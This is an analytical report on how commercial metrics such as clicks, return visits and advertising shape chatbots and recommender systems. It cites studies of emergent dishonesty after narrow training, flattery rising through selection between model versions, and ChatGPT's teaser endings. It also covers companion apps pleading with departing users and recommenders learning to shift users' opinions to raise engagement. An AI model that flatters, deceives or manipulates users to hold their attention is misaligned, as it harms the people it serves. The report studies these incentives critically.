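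Writing text that attracts clicks was the planned behaviour. Anything else the model did to earn clicks would be unplanned, and Jiang and colleagues mention one small example. The model tended to write advertisements that were too long, so they added a penalty for length:

average r − β × (distance from the earlier model) − α × (length)

where α is the weight on length. Length is easy to notice and measure. An exaggerated claim is harder to detect, and the main results cover clicks, views and the number of advertisements, but not accuracy. The experiment therefore cannot tell us whether AdLlama misrepresented products more often than the earlier model did.

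There are reasons to expect less deception than in El and Zou's simulation. An advertiser knows its own product and can reject a false description, though it wants clicks and may accept a mild exaggeration. AdLlama learned from a single batch of past results, so the success of its own advertisements could not reinforce any false claims in them. Meta suggests using the results of AI-written advertisements in further rounds of training, which would make that possible.

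Clicks are also a proxy for what advertisers want, which is usually purchases. Meta used clicks because purchases are too rare to give a reliable signal. An exaggerated advertisement may attract more clicks from people who then lose interest, and training on clicks would reinforce the exaggeration. Training on purchases would correct that error, but it could still reinforce claims that buyers find to be false only after paying.

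### Can the effect spread?

A model uses the same weights for everything, so training it to write misleading sales pitches might also make it less honest in other tasks. It could learn a narrow rule about pitches or a broader tendency to say whatever achieves its goal. If both earn the same reward, the reward doesn't favour the narrow rule.

Researchers have found that the effects of narrow training can spread in this way, and they call this emergent misalignment. In the original finding, models trained to write insecure code also behaved badly on unrelated subjects. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this extends to dishonesty. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on wrong answers to mathematical problems and then pressured it to misstate facts. Its honesty score was 34.3, compared with 56.9 after training on correct mathematics. Most of their comparisons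 went in this direction, but not all.

Small amounts of bad data sometimes made models less honest. When harmful medical answers made up just 1% of an otherwise ordinary training set, the honesty score of one Qwen model fell by 25% from its original level, and Llama's fell by 8%. The models' scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge hardly fell, so a company that checked only those would not have noticed the drop in honesty.

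Hu and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to a commercial product. They trained a model on therapy conversations rated by simulated users, and varied the share of users who wanted harmful validation. On a separate test of deception, the model behaved deceptively in 27.9% of cases when no users wanted harmful validation, 30.5% when 10% did, and 28.8% when 20% did. The published percentages fit a test of roughly 180 questions, so the first two rates differ by only four or five answers. The rate was 36.5% when all users wanted harmful validation, which is more convincing evidence of an effect, but such a population is much less realistic.

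*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found broad misalignment after reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded bad advice. But natural, human-written data caused it only when the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. This matters for commercial training because most advertisements and customer conversations are not deliberately wrong. However, the paper also found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and misleading sales copy is more likely to be subtle. The misalignment can also be easy to reverse, as 200 harmless examples completely removed it from a model trained on insecure code.

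The evidence about commercial data is therefore indirect. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, harmful habits learned in one setting often carried over to others, but the approval came from simulated users. El and Zou looked for harmful content in the same kind of text they had trained each model to write. Nobody in these studies trained a model on real clicks or purchases and then tested its honesty on unrelated subjects.

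The danger also depends on what else the model is used for. Meta trained AdLlama as a separate model for advertising text, so if the training had made it less honest in general, the effect would have been mostly limited to advertisements. If a company trained its main assistant on sales, the same loss of honesty could also affect its answers about medicine, law and personal problems.

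## Choosing between model versions by product metrics

A company can keep clicks and sales out of training and still end up with a model that helps its revenue, if it makes several versions and releases the one with the best product metrics. None of the versions learns from those metrics, but choosing between them this way favours whatever habits go with a high score.

### Picking the best of ten

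Versions of a model differ even when the developer has one aim, because of changes in the training data, the weights on the reward signals or the random numbers used in training. A company might make ten versions that vary in how often users return and in how much the model flatters them. If the correlation between the two across versions is 0.3, return visits account for only 9% of the variation in flattery.

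If return visits follow a bell curve, the best of ten versions will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. At a correlation of 0.3, each standard deviation of return visits comes with an average of 0.3 standard deviations of flattery. The expected rise in flattery is therefore

0.3 × 1.54 = 0.46 standard deviations per release

If the company builds each new set of ten versions from the one it last released, and the spread and correlation stay the same, flattery is expected to rise by about 2.3 after five releases. A version at that level would be more flattering than about 99% of the versions the company could have made at the start.

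| Versions compared | Lead of the best in return visits | Rise in flattery per release | After five releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.35 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 3.8 |

Comparing 100 versions instead of ten raises the effect of selection by only about 60%, whereas doubling the number of releases doubles it. A single release would be hard to judge, because in this example about a third of releases would be less flattering than the average candidate by chance. Over many releases, these chance differences partly cancel out while the effect of selection accumulates. Animal breeders see the same thing when they select for one trait and another changes with it.

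The correlation of 0.3 is invented, and the calculation assumes that the company looks only at return visits and measures them perfectly. If half of the variation in its measurements were noise, the rise per release would fall from 0.46 to 0.33. Selecting for return visits would increase flattery just as much if flattery did not cause the visits and a warm tone produced both. The most doubtful assumption is that the correlation persists. Users may enjoy a little flattery and dislike a lot of it, in which case the correlation would shrink or turn negative after a few releases.

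The nearest known case is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, though OpenAI had also trained that version on thumbs-up clicks. More recent updates have been frequent enough for selection to matter. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list five changes to the style or tone of ChatGPT's everyday model between 22 January and 28 May 2026. This does not look like the steady drift in the example, since the January change made the model more conversational and one in February made it more measured. However, the entries don't include how many versions OpenAI compared or which metrics it used.

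According to the same notes, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking works on an answer in two of its settings in January 2026, because users seemed to prefer faster responses. In February, after more testing, it cut the time slightly further in one of them. People notice a delay at once but may not notice a slightly worse answer, and shorter thinking is probably also cheaper for OpenAI. The January change also accidentally shortened thinking in the Extended setting, which is meant for more careful answers, and OpenAI didn't restore it until 4 February.

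A company can withdraw a popular version because of other measurements. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model within a week because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. Such monitoring protects users only from problems that someone has thought to measure.

### ChatGPT's teaser-style endings

In early 2026, ChatGPT often ended its answers by hinting at something more interesting to come. On 16 March, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, then the everyday model, to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.3 Instant Update to Curb ChatGPT’s Teaser-Style Follow-Ups*, users on Reddit and other forums had called the endings annoying and engagement-driven, and some said they had stopped using ChatGPT.

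The habit of ending answers with a teasing offer predates GPT-5.3. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), compares the model's answers with GPT-5.2 Instant's. Asked about baseball's biggest signing of the winter, GPT-5.2 offered to explain whether the deal helped competitive balance or "quietly undermines it". GPT-5.3 offered to explain "why this offseason felt quieter than expected despite huge implications". OpenAI published the second answer as an improvement, so the people who picked it probably saw nothing wrong with its ending. This is evidence against a secret plan to bait users, but not against an open decision to end answers with an offer.

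Selection could have produced the endings if versions with more teasers drew more replies or return visits and so did better in A/B tests. Training could also have produced them if raters or a grading model treated an offer of more help as a sign of a helpful answer. Or they could have been a side effect of OpenAI's effort to give GPT-5.3 Instant fewer "dead ends", by which it mostly meant needless refusals, because a model could learn from this to leave every answer open. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 also ended answers this way.

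The timing of OpenAI's advertising test is weak evidence that advertising explains the behaviour. Longer conversations have room for more advertisements, and the test started five weeks before the March update. But GPT-5.2 was already in use when the test began, and there are no dated counts of its endings to show whether they changed afterwards.

OpenAI's internal records could probably show whether selection between versions caused the teaser endings. If it did, the released version should have more teasers than the versions rejected in the same round. If the cause was training that all the versions shared, they should have teasers at similar rates. If OpenAI asked for such endings in its instructions to raters or in the system prompt, they were planned. Outsiders can count teasers in saved conversations to find out when they became more common, but this wouldn't explain why.

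OpenAI's decision to reduce the teasers shows that it was not trying to get as many messages as possible whatever the consequences, but it may still have cared about engagement. If the teasers were driving people away, a company that cared only about return visits would have removed them too.

### Pleas in companion apps

Companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an AI character, also produce replies that keep people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six of these apps respond to a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers classified 200 replies from each app.

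| App | Manipulative replies | Advertisements | Paid extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31.0% | No | Yes |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others claimed that the character would be hurt, tempted the user with a reason to stay or described physically holding the user back. The paper's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the five apps other than Flourish, and the average with Flourish included is 31.2%.

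De Freitas and colleagues found goodbyes in 11.5% to 23.2% of chats in three other sets of conversations, and in more than half of some of the longest ones. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette, in *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), that a goodbye is a moment that an app earning money from engagement is "tempted to leverage". But this motive does not establish how the pleas got there, and the paper leaves open whether they came from optimisation, developers' prompts or fine-tuning, and whether the designers knew how common they were.

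Advertising doesn't clearly explain the differences between apps. Chai carries advertisements and had the lowest rate of the five, while Replika and Character.ai had no advertisements and still sent users pleading messages in more than a quarter of cases. A companion app can let people leave politely, as Flourish does. But Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation and focuses on well-being, so it may differ from the others in many ways besides revenue, including its instructions and training.

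The characters may explain part of the result. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and a character whose author made it jealous or needy will naturally object to a goodbye. Users and rankings, rather than managers, could also be selecting for clingy characters. If these characters hold people's attention for longer, they may become popular and then be shown to more people. Replika offers a single companion, so neither explanation accounts for its 31%.

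Researchers could test where the pleas to stay come from by giving the same character description to another company's model. If the description caused them, that model should make them too. If they came from choosing between versions of the app's own model, they should become more common from one release to the next while the character stays the same, and the released version should plead more than the versions the company rejected. An instruction to delay departing users would show that the pleas were planned.

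De Freitas and colleagues also measured whether the pleas work. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted with a GPT-4-based companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a short exchange with a fictional app and rated their intention to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further time | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
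|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 45.6 |
| Hint of "one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43.0 |
| Physical restraint | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 73.8 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60.2 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 47.9 |
| Claim of emotional need | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70.0 |

A company that chose versions by session length would favour all these tactics over a polite goodbye. If it chose by whether people kept the app, it would probably reject restraint and neediness. But it would have no reason to reject the hint of "one more thing", which produced the most messages and no significant increase in people's intention to leave. A longer-term metric catches many harmful changes but could fail to rule out the most effective tactic.

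In a third experiment, among people who had chatted for 15 minutes, the hint raised curiosity from 52.5 to 67.7 on a 100-point scale but did not raise enjoyment of the conversation, which was 56.8 with the hint and 57.7 without it. In Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas added that people are poor at detecting this kind of manipulation.

Some of the additional engagement came from people who were still trying to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had said they were leaving and then sent at least one more message. In 75.4% of them, the person said again that they were leaving. A dashboard that counts messages would record these as engagement.

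The hint closely resembles ChatGPT's teasers, and the complaints about those suggest that users may tire of it. Participants saw the hint only once, and those who rated their intention to leave were imagining an app they had never used, so their reactions may differ from those of someone who has seen a teaser at the end of every answer for a week.

### Advertisements kept apart from the answer

If companies choose model versions by product metrics, advertising revenue can still affect answers even when advertisements are kept separate from them. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how much this matters.

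OpenAI says that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several messages, runs the auctions and places the advertisements. Information therefore passes from the conversation to the advertising system.

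Even if the advertising system passes nothing back to the chat model, revenue could affect later answers when OpenAI decides which version to release. A version that got people to describe what they wanted to buy would give the advertising system more information for choosing ads. It would then do better in any A/B test that included revenue, even though it had never received an ad as input.

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues that even advertisements shown separately from a chatbot's responses create an incentive to optimise for how long people use it and how often they return, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. It adds that researchers are still learning how the goals given to models translate into behaviour, so an advertising-based system could have unpredictable results.

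The engagement argument applies directly to OpenAI's arrangement, and the ten-version example shows how the incentive could take effect. The argument about unpredictability is weaker because it depends on the advertising goal somehow reaching the model. Anthropic gives the example of an assistant that considers whether a user's mention of trouble sleeping is a chance to make a sale. OpenAI says it has not built such an assistant. Anthropic also accepts that more transparent or opt-in advertising might avoid some of its concerns.

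OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same users, so neither is a neutral judge. AIChief's *OpenAI COO expect an evolving ad strategy* reports that Altman called Anthropic "dishonest" over its Super Bowl commercials and accused it of making an expensive product for "rich people". He has a serious case for free access, since someone who can't afford a subscription may prefer a chatbot with advertisements to none. OpenAI says advertising helps pay for the computing behind its free and cheapest plans.

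Altman has made an argument about Google, another competitor, that is much like Anthropic's. PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* quotes him in November 2025 as saying that "ads on a Google search are dependent on Google doing badly". Presumably he meant that people who find what they need in the results have no reason to click on an advertisement. The same reasoning could apply to ChatGPT, because an advertisement below an answer is more attractive when the answer leaves something unresolved.

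OpenAI has promised not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, but a company could keep that promise and still choose the version that brings people back most often, since frequent short visits need not add up to more time. It is also unclear whether "optimise" covers choosing between finished versions or only training them. OpenAI was tracking return visits well before it sold advertisements, so advertising strengthened an existing incentive.

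Outsiders can't easily check the claim that answers are independent. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* argues that users would need access to training data or fine-tuning processes to find out whether answers subtly favour a product. Even that access might not be enough when a company chooses between model versions by product metrics, because the training data could be free of commercial signals. The evidence would then be in the list of rejected versions, their scores and the reasons for the final choice.

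### Subscriptions also reward retention

Anthropic's claim that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer" is too strong. The company earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts, so it also wants people to come back. A flattering model may keep subscribers as well as it keeps an audience for advertisers.

Advertising and subscription businesses differ in what one more message is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a message costs the company 1 cent to answer and brings in 2 cents of advertising. Each extra message then earns a cent immediately, whether or not the user returns. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in no extra revenue by sending another message, so the message pays for itself only if it raises the chance of renewal by more than 0.05 percentage points. A habit that adds 100 messages a month would have to raise that chance by more than five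 points.

A flat subscription therefore gives the company less reason to stretch out conversations, but it can still reward flattery, attachment and anything else that makes cancelling unpleasant. Many companion apps are also free at first and charge later. In the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Companions Trap Users Through Addictive Design (with Claire Boine)*, Boine, a researcher in technology law, discusses how this pricing model can foster dependency. Business contracts can also create problems, because a supplier that charges by the amount of text a model produces earns more from a long answer than from a short one.

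### Can the separation last?

Anthropic predicts that advertising incentives will spread into revenue targets and product development and blur boundaries that were once clear. Newspapers are the best counterexample, since many depended on advertising for generations while keeping their advertising departments out of the newsroom.

Newspapers had some advantages in keeping advertisers from influencing what they printed. Readers who lost trust in one paper could buy another, and a disguised advertisement put the paper's reputation at risk for a modest gain. An editor also knows when an advertiser is applying pressure, and can refuse or resign. When a company picks the model version with better product metrics, its staff may not notice any commercial pressure, because no advertiser has asked for anything.

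The separation also never stopped editors from chasing readers. Many news sites now try several headlines for the same article and keep the one that attracts the most clicks. That headline earns the most advertising revenue, even though no advertiser influenced the article.

A chatbot company could go further than newspapers do by keeping revenue and engagement out of its release decisions. But if it ignored return visits completely, it would lose some useful evidence, since people also come back to a chatbot because it helped them.

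## Systems that raise a metric by changing the user

A product's metrics depend on its users as well as on what it shows them. A news site can get more clicks by predicting its readers' tastes better. It will also get more clicks if those tastes become easier to predict, and its recommendations may cause that change without anyone intending it.

Most of the research concerns recommender systems on platforms funded largely by advertising. Changing people's behaviour is sometimes what a system's designers intend. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If it works, drivers brake and the predicted crash doesn't happen. A change is a problem when it raises the metric without benefiting the person.

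### A diagram of the incentive

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw the problem as a causal diagram, in which an arrow from A to B means that A affects B. The system has an estimate of the user's original opinions and uses it to choose posts. The posts then affect clicks along two paths:

posts → clicks

posts → influenced opinions → clicks

On the upper path, which is the intended one, users click on posts that interest them. On the lower path, the posts change users' opinions, which changes what they click on.

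Everitt and colleagues define an incentive to control opinions by starting with a system that already makes the best possible choices. They then imagine that the user sees the same posts but holds the opinions that other posts would have produced. If this changes the expected number of clicks, the system has an "instrumental control incentive" on the user's opinions. In a hypothetical example, a calm user clicks on 10% of the posts, and the same user, made angry, would click on 14%. The posts are the same in both cases, so the difference of four percentage points comes only from the change in the user's opinions.

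They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the system's decision, through the opinions, to the reward, which means that posts must influence opinions and opinions must influence clicks. An earlier paper, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), suggests that the incentive might favour strong feelings because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. A diagram cannot show how strong the incentive is, or whether a given system would learn to act on it.

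Nobody can stop posts from influencing people, so Everitt and colleagues propose changing the reward instead. The developer would use a separate model to predict what the user would have clicked on before the system influenced their opinions, and reward the system for those predicted clicks instead of actual ones. Changing the user's opinions would then not increase the system's reward.

Companies usually build models of users' preferences from past clicks, which already include people's reactions to earlier recommendations. *Discovering Agents* (2022) argues that a system rewarded for satisfying such a model may still be steering people, because the model depends on how people respond to being steered. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) raises a practical objection to relying on a model of a user's earlier preferences. If the user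 takes up politics of their own accord, the system will go on showing them very little of it.

Removing a system's incentive to change its users may not stop it from changing them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, removed this incentive from a simulated news recommender, and users' tastes still drifted, though more slowly. An accurate recommender shows people the same topic repeatedly, and in the simulation repeated exposure increased their interest in it, so their tastes changed as a side effect of accurate recommendations.

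### How a short-sighted learner can still change its users

Developers can reward a system only for the present click so that it has nothing to gain from making the user easier to please next month. Krueger and colleagues found that this precaution can fail because of how developers train the system. They call an existing incentive "hidden" if the learner behaves as if it were absent, and "revealed" if the learner would act on it given enough training.

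The test is a small game. In each round, the learner either defects or cooperates. Cooperating lowers its current score by half a point and raises its score in the next round by a full point. A learner that maximizes only its current score should always defect. Cooperation is the failure here because it represents giving up reward now to cause a change that brings more reward later, as a recommender might do by changing its users.

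Learners trained the ordinary way passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, a second process that trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Large populations often failed, especially when replacements were frequent.

The arithmetic shows why. A learner that cooperates with probability p scores, on average,

p/2 − 1/2

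points per round. One that happens to cooperate 90% of the time averages −0.05, and one that cooperates 10% of the time averages −0.45. The outer loop copies the higher scorer. None of the learners had any reason to look ahead, but the process that chose between them rewarded those that behaved as if they did.

A company that keeps whichever model version has the best product metrics is also running an outer loop. If the comparison lasts long enough for users to change, the winning version could be the one that changed them. A company makes far fewer such choices than the training program in the experiment did, so I expect any effect to build up more slowly.

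Krueger and colleagues also found this behaviour without an outer loop. They tested Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past results, and set it to give no weight to future rewards. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its previous action, so it tended to cooperate in rounds that already carried the bonus from having cooperated before, and it credited that bonus to the current choice instead of the previous one.

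One remedy is to rotate the learners through copies of the game, so that one learner's investment benefits another. In most cases this reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen in ordinary training, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The remedy did not work well in a more realistic simulation of a news site with several types of user. Each article shown to a user raised their interest in its topic, and users who got articles they liked came back more often. With an outer loop and 20 recommenders, predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further. The audience also changed faster, and typically ended up with only one type of user. A system can evidently improve its metric without persuading anybody, if hard-to-predict users leave.

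Krueger and colleagues built these changes in users into their simulation, so the results are not evidence that real news sites change their readers. The results show that an outer loop can increase such changes when they are possible. It did so only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, and it reduced the changes among less accurate ones.

### Simulated recommenders that plan ahead

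Some recommenders are openly designed to increase long-term engagement. Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "user tampering" for cases where such a system manipulates a user's opinions through its recommendations to raise that engagement. By their criterion, a system exploits user tampering if it sometimes recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend in a world where recommendations had no effect on people's preferences.

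In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender offers a user 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. Whenever partisan users see an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect loosely on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation.

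The recommender learned a three-stage strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's politics. In the second quarter it mostly showed articles from the opposing side, which the user seldom clicked on, and in the second half it showed articles from the user's own side. It used this strategy on both left-wing and right-wing users, including users who had not appeared in training. The simulation gave it no way to polarise centrists, and it showed them what they already liked.

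A recommender might show many articles that a user is unlikely to click because doing so can raise total clicks over a long session. Suppose each right-wing article makes a left-wing user 5% more likely to click on left-wing ones (an invented figure). Showing 30 left-wing articles brings 12 clicks on average. If the first eight are right-wing instead, the chance of a left-wing click rises from 40% to about 59%, and the session brings about 13.8 clicks. In a session of only 15 articles, the same eight would reduce the total from 6 clicks to about 4.9, so tampering raises clicks only if the session is long enough.

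The gain from tampering in the simulation was not large either. A crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar rewards. A company might therefore lose little by ruling out tampering. But the learner learned to tamper every time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it, so the company could not rely on training to produce the harmless alternative.

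In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose that, before releasing a recommender, developers estimate how it would change users' preferences. The developer trains a model on records of what users saw and chose, then uses it to simulate how those preferences would develop under the new system.

That leaves the question of which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues do not try to define them. They measure how well the posts a user chose would suit two other versions of the same person: one who kept their initial preferences, and one whose preferences developed under random recommendations, as a stand-in for natural change. A developer can also add these two scores to the training objective, which penalises the recommender for moving users far from either. The simulated results were as follows:

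| Recommender | Engagement, actual preferences | Engagement, initial preferences | Engagement, "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-term with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-term one, but with posts that users would originally have found worthless. An engagement dashboard would show only the results under users' actual preferences, not their original ones, and this system looks best by that measure.

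The penalty reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe the engagement lost to the penalty as slight, but few advertising businesses would see a 30% loss that way. The penalty doesn't seem to have hurt the short-term system, whose engagement rose a little.

These figures assume perfect knowledge of how preferences change. When the researchers instead used a model learned from simulated users' choices, the penalised system still ranked above the unpenalised one, but the unpenalised system looked better than it was. They had also designed the simulation so that users with certain preferences behaved more predictably, so the recommender could do better by shifting users towards those preferences. A random feed is also a doubtful standard of what is natural, because someone who came to love opera through good recommendations would count as a deviation.

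Real users' habits change in response to what a company shows them. In Google's long-term tests, described earlier, people became less willing to click on advertisements after seeing poor ones. In the simulations, a learner also exploits such changes, but the evidence that this happens on real platforms is much less clear.

### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* reports, from internal documents, that in late 2017 people were commenting on, liking and resharing Facebook posts less than before. That December, the company planned to rank its News Feed by a new metric called "meaningful social interactions". Publicly, it explained the change in terms of well-being, saying in *Hard Questions* (2017) that it wanted the site to be "more about social interaction and less about spending time".

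The metric gave points for each kind of response. According to CBS News, a like was worth one point in 2018, while an emoji reaction, including the angry face, or a reshare was worth five. A comment was worth 15, and an angry comment counted as much as a friendly one. People who commented to complain about a post therefore unknowingly made similar posts more likely to appear.

Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report that Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, told Facebook in an autumn 2018 email that the most divisive material was spreading best, which gave publishers a reason to make more of it. His example was a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them critical or part of arguments about race. Under the point values Facebook used for ranking in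 2018, those responses were worth as much as 305,000 likes, though the ranking also used other factors. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care had trouble spreading.

When Facebook first gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a like, one employee asked whether this would favour controversial posts over agreeable ones, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Does Facebook reward outrage*. Machine Learning Times' *Five Points for Anger, One for a ‘Like’* reports that the theory behind the weights was that posts with many reactions kept people engaged, which was the key to Facebook's business. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

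Facebook eventually reduced the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity did not fall, according to documents reported by Nieman Lab (2021). By that measure, at least, the company had gained nothing from the anger. This also illustrates the earlier point that accidents can become decisions. Nobody seems to have asked for angrier posts in 2018, but Facebook knew the weight's effect after the 2019 finding.

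Facebook disputed the wider charge. In Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, a spokesperson argued that partisan divisions are older than Facebook and that engagement with friends and family is better for people's well-being than the alternative. About 14 months after the change, the tracking company NewsWhip found that articles on divisive subjects had risen and that the angry reaction dominated many pages, but Nieman Lab cautioned that the same content might have risen without the ranking change.

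The documents are good evidence that a metric can favour material its designers did not want. They are weaker evidence that Facebook changed its readers, because people may have reacted to different posts as they always would have. The clearest change in behaviour was among publishers, who could see which posts spread. Their new posts were then among those Facebook could select for everyone's feed.

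### Twitter's ranking and the 2020 election experiments

To measure a ranking's effect on people, researchers have to separate it from people's own choices. Studies of extreme videos on YouTube, for instance, found that viewers often arrived through subscriptions or links from other sites, although many observers had earlier blamed YouTube's recommendations for leading people there.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) made this separation for Twitter, now X, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. The table gives some of the differences between the ranked and the most recent tweets, in standard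 deviations.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side (both +0.24), and they made readers feel worse about that side (−0.17). The ranking showed people political tweets that they said they wanted less, but Twitter's own experiments had found that it made people spend more time on the site.

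Milli and colleagues expected the ranking to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their rankings keep users coming back. Readers did feel slightly happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. Testing for return visits had not removed the unpleasant emotions, perhaps because such emotions don't stop people from returning.

Asking people what they want also has a drawback. When the researchers re-ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell. But hostility fell mostly because people saw fewer attacks on their own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

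The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They rated each tweet immediately, so the study measured passing reactions to particular tweets and cannot show whether months of such tweets would change anyone.

Experiments around the 2020 US election found little lasting change in users. Guess and colleagues measured how Facebook's and Instagram's ranking affected users' attitudes between two weeks and three months after their experiment began. According to Milli and colleagues, that study found no significant effect on affective polarisation, or dislike of the other political side. A companion study found that reshared posts spread political news but did not detectably affect beliefs or opinions.

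This counts against the strongest reading of the simulations, in which a recommender polarises its users within a session of 30 articles, but it does not rule out slower effects. The experiments changed only some users' feeds and left everyone else's posts as they were, so they could not detect the kind of change Peretti described, in which a ranking alters what people publish. Most participants had also presumably used the platforms for years, and three months with a different feed may not undo any effects of that use.

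Political loyalty is also a demanding test. A system can raise its metrics by changing only what people click on or how often they open the app, and those habits are probably easier to shift than how they vote.

### What carries over to chatbots with memory

Both arrows in the diagram apply to chatbots. A chatbot's answers can change what people believe and how much they rely on it, and the same people later rate its answers and decide whether to keep paying. Krueger and colleagues point out that the problem can arise whenever developers train on human feedback, because one way to get better feedback is to make people easier to satisfy. A model that did this would be creating users who welcome harmful advice, which goes further than learning to recognise those who already do.

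Memory strengthens the arrows in the diagram. Stored notes give the chatbot an estimate of the user's opinions, like the one shown there, and let one conversation affect another months later. But memory does not create an incentive by itself. If a developer trains a model only on ratings of single answers, the user's behaviour next month does not directly affect the reward. A longer-term incentive is more likely to come from the company's outer loop, when the company compares versions of the chatbot by how many users stay.

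The claim that a deployed chatbot has raised its metrics by changing its users is still conjecture. The experiments in this section used simulations and social-media feeds, and none followed chatbot users over months. A chatbot could influence people more than a feed does, because it talks to one person at a time and can answer objections, or less, because people usually come to it with a task in mind.

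Reliance seems to me the most likely form of the problem, because it requires no manipulation. Suppose someone asks a chatbot ten questions a month about spreadsheets. One version only supplies the formulas. Another explains them well enough that the person needs 10% less help each month, and after six months asks only about five questions a month. A one-week A/B test would hardly detect the difference, but the version that only supplies formulas would score higher in a six-month test that counted messages.

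This complicates the earlier case for measuring over longer periods. A long test can detect harm that drives users away, but if the product has changed its users, a long test also gives that change more time to raise the score. In the spreadsheet example, the outcome could still go the other way if the person who learned something came to trust the chatbot more and brought it harder questions.

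## Testing the product with and without the incentive

A developer can run paired tests that outsiders usually can't, because it can take any commercial element out of its own product.

### A paired test, step by step

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that recommends hotels, and some hotels pay it a commission. It could test the chatbot as follows:

1. List every commercial element that can reach the model. Here these might be a line about partners in the system prompt, commission rates in the hotel database, paid results from a search tool and stored notes about what the customer has bought.
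2. Switch one element off and keep the rest of the product the same, including the model version, the customer's words, the memory, the date and the hotels on offer. Then test all the elements together, because two of them may reinforce each other.
3. Choose at random which hotel is the partner, and shuffle the order of the list.
4. Run each request several times in both versions, alternating between them in case the model or a tool changes during the test.
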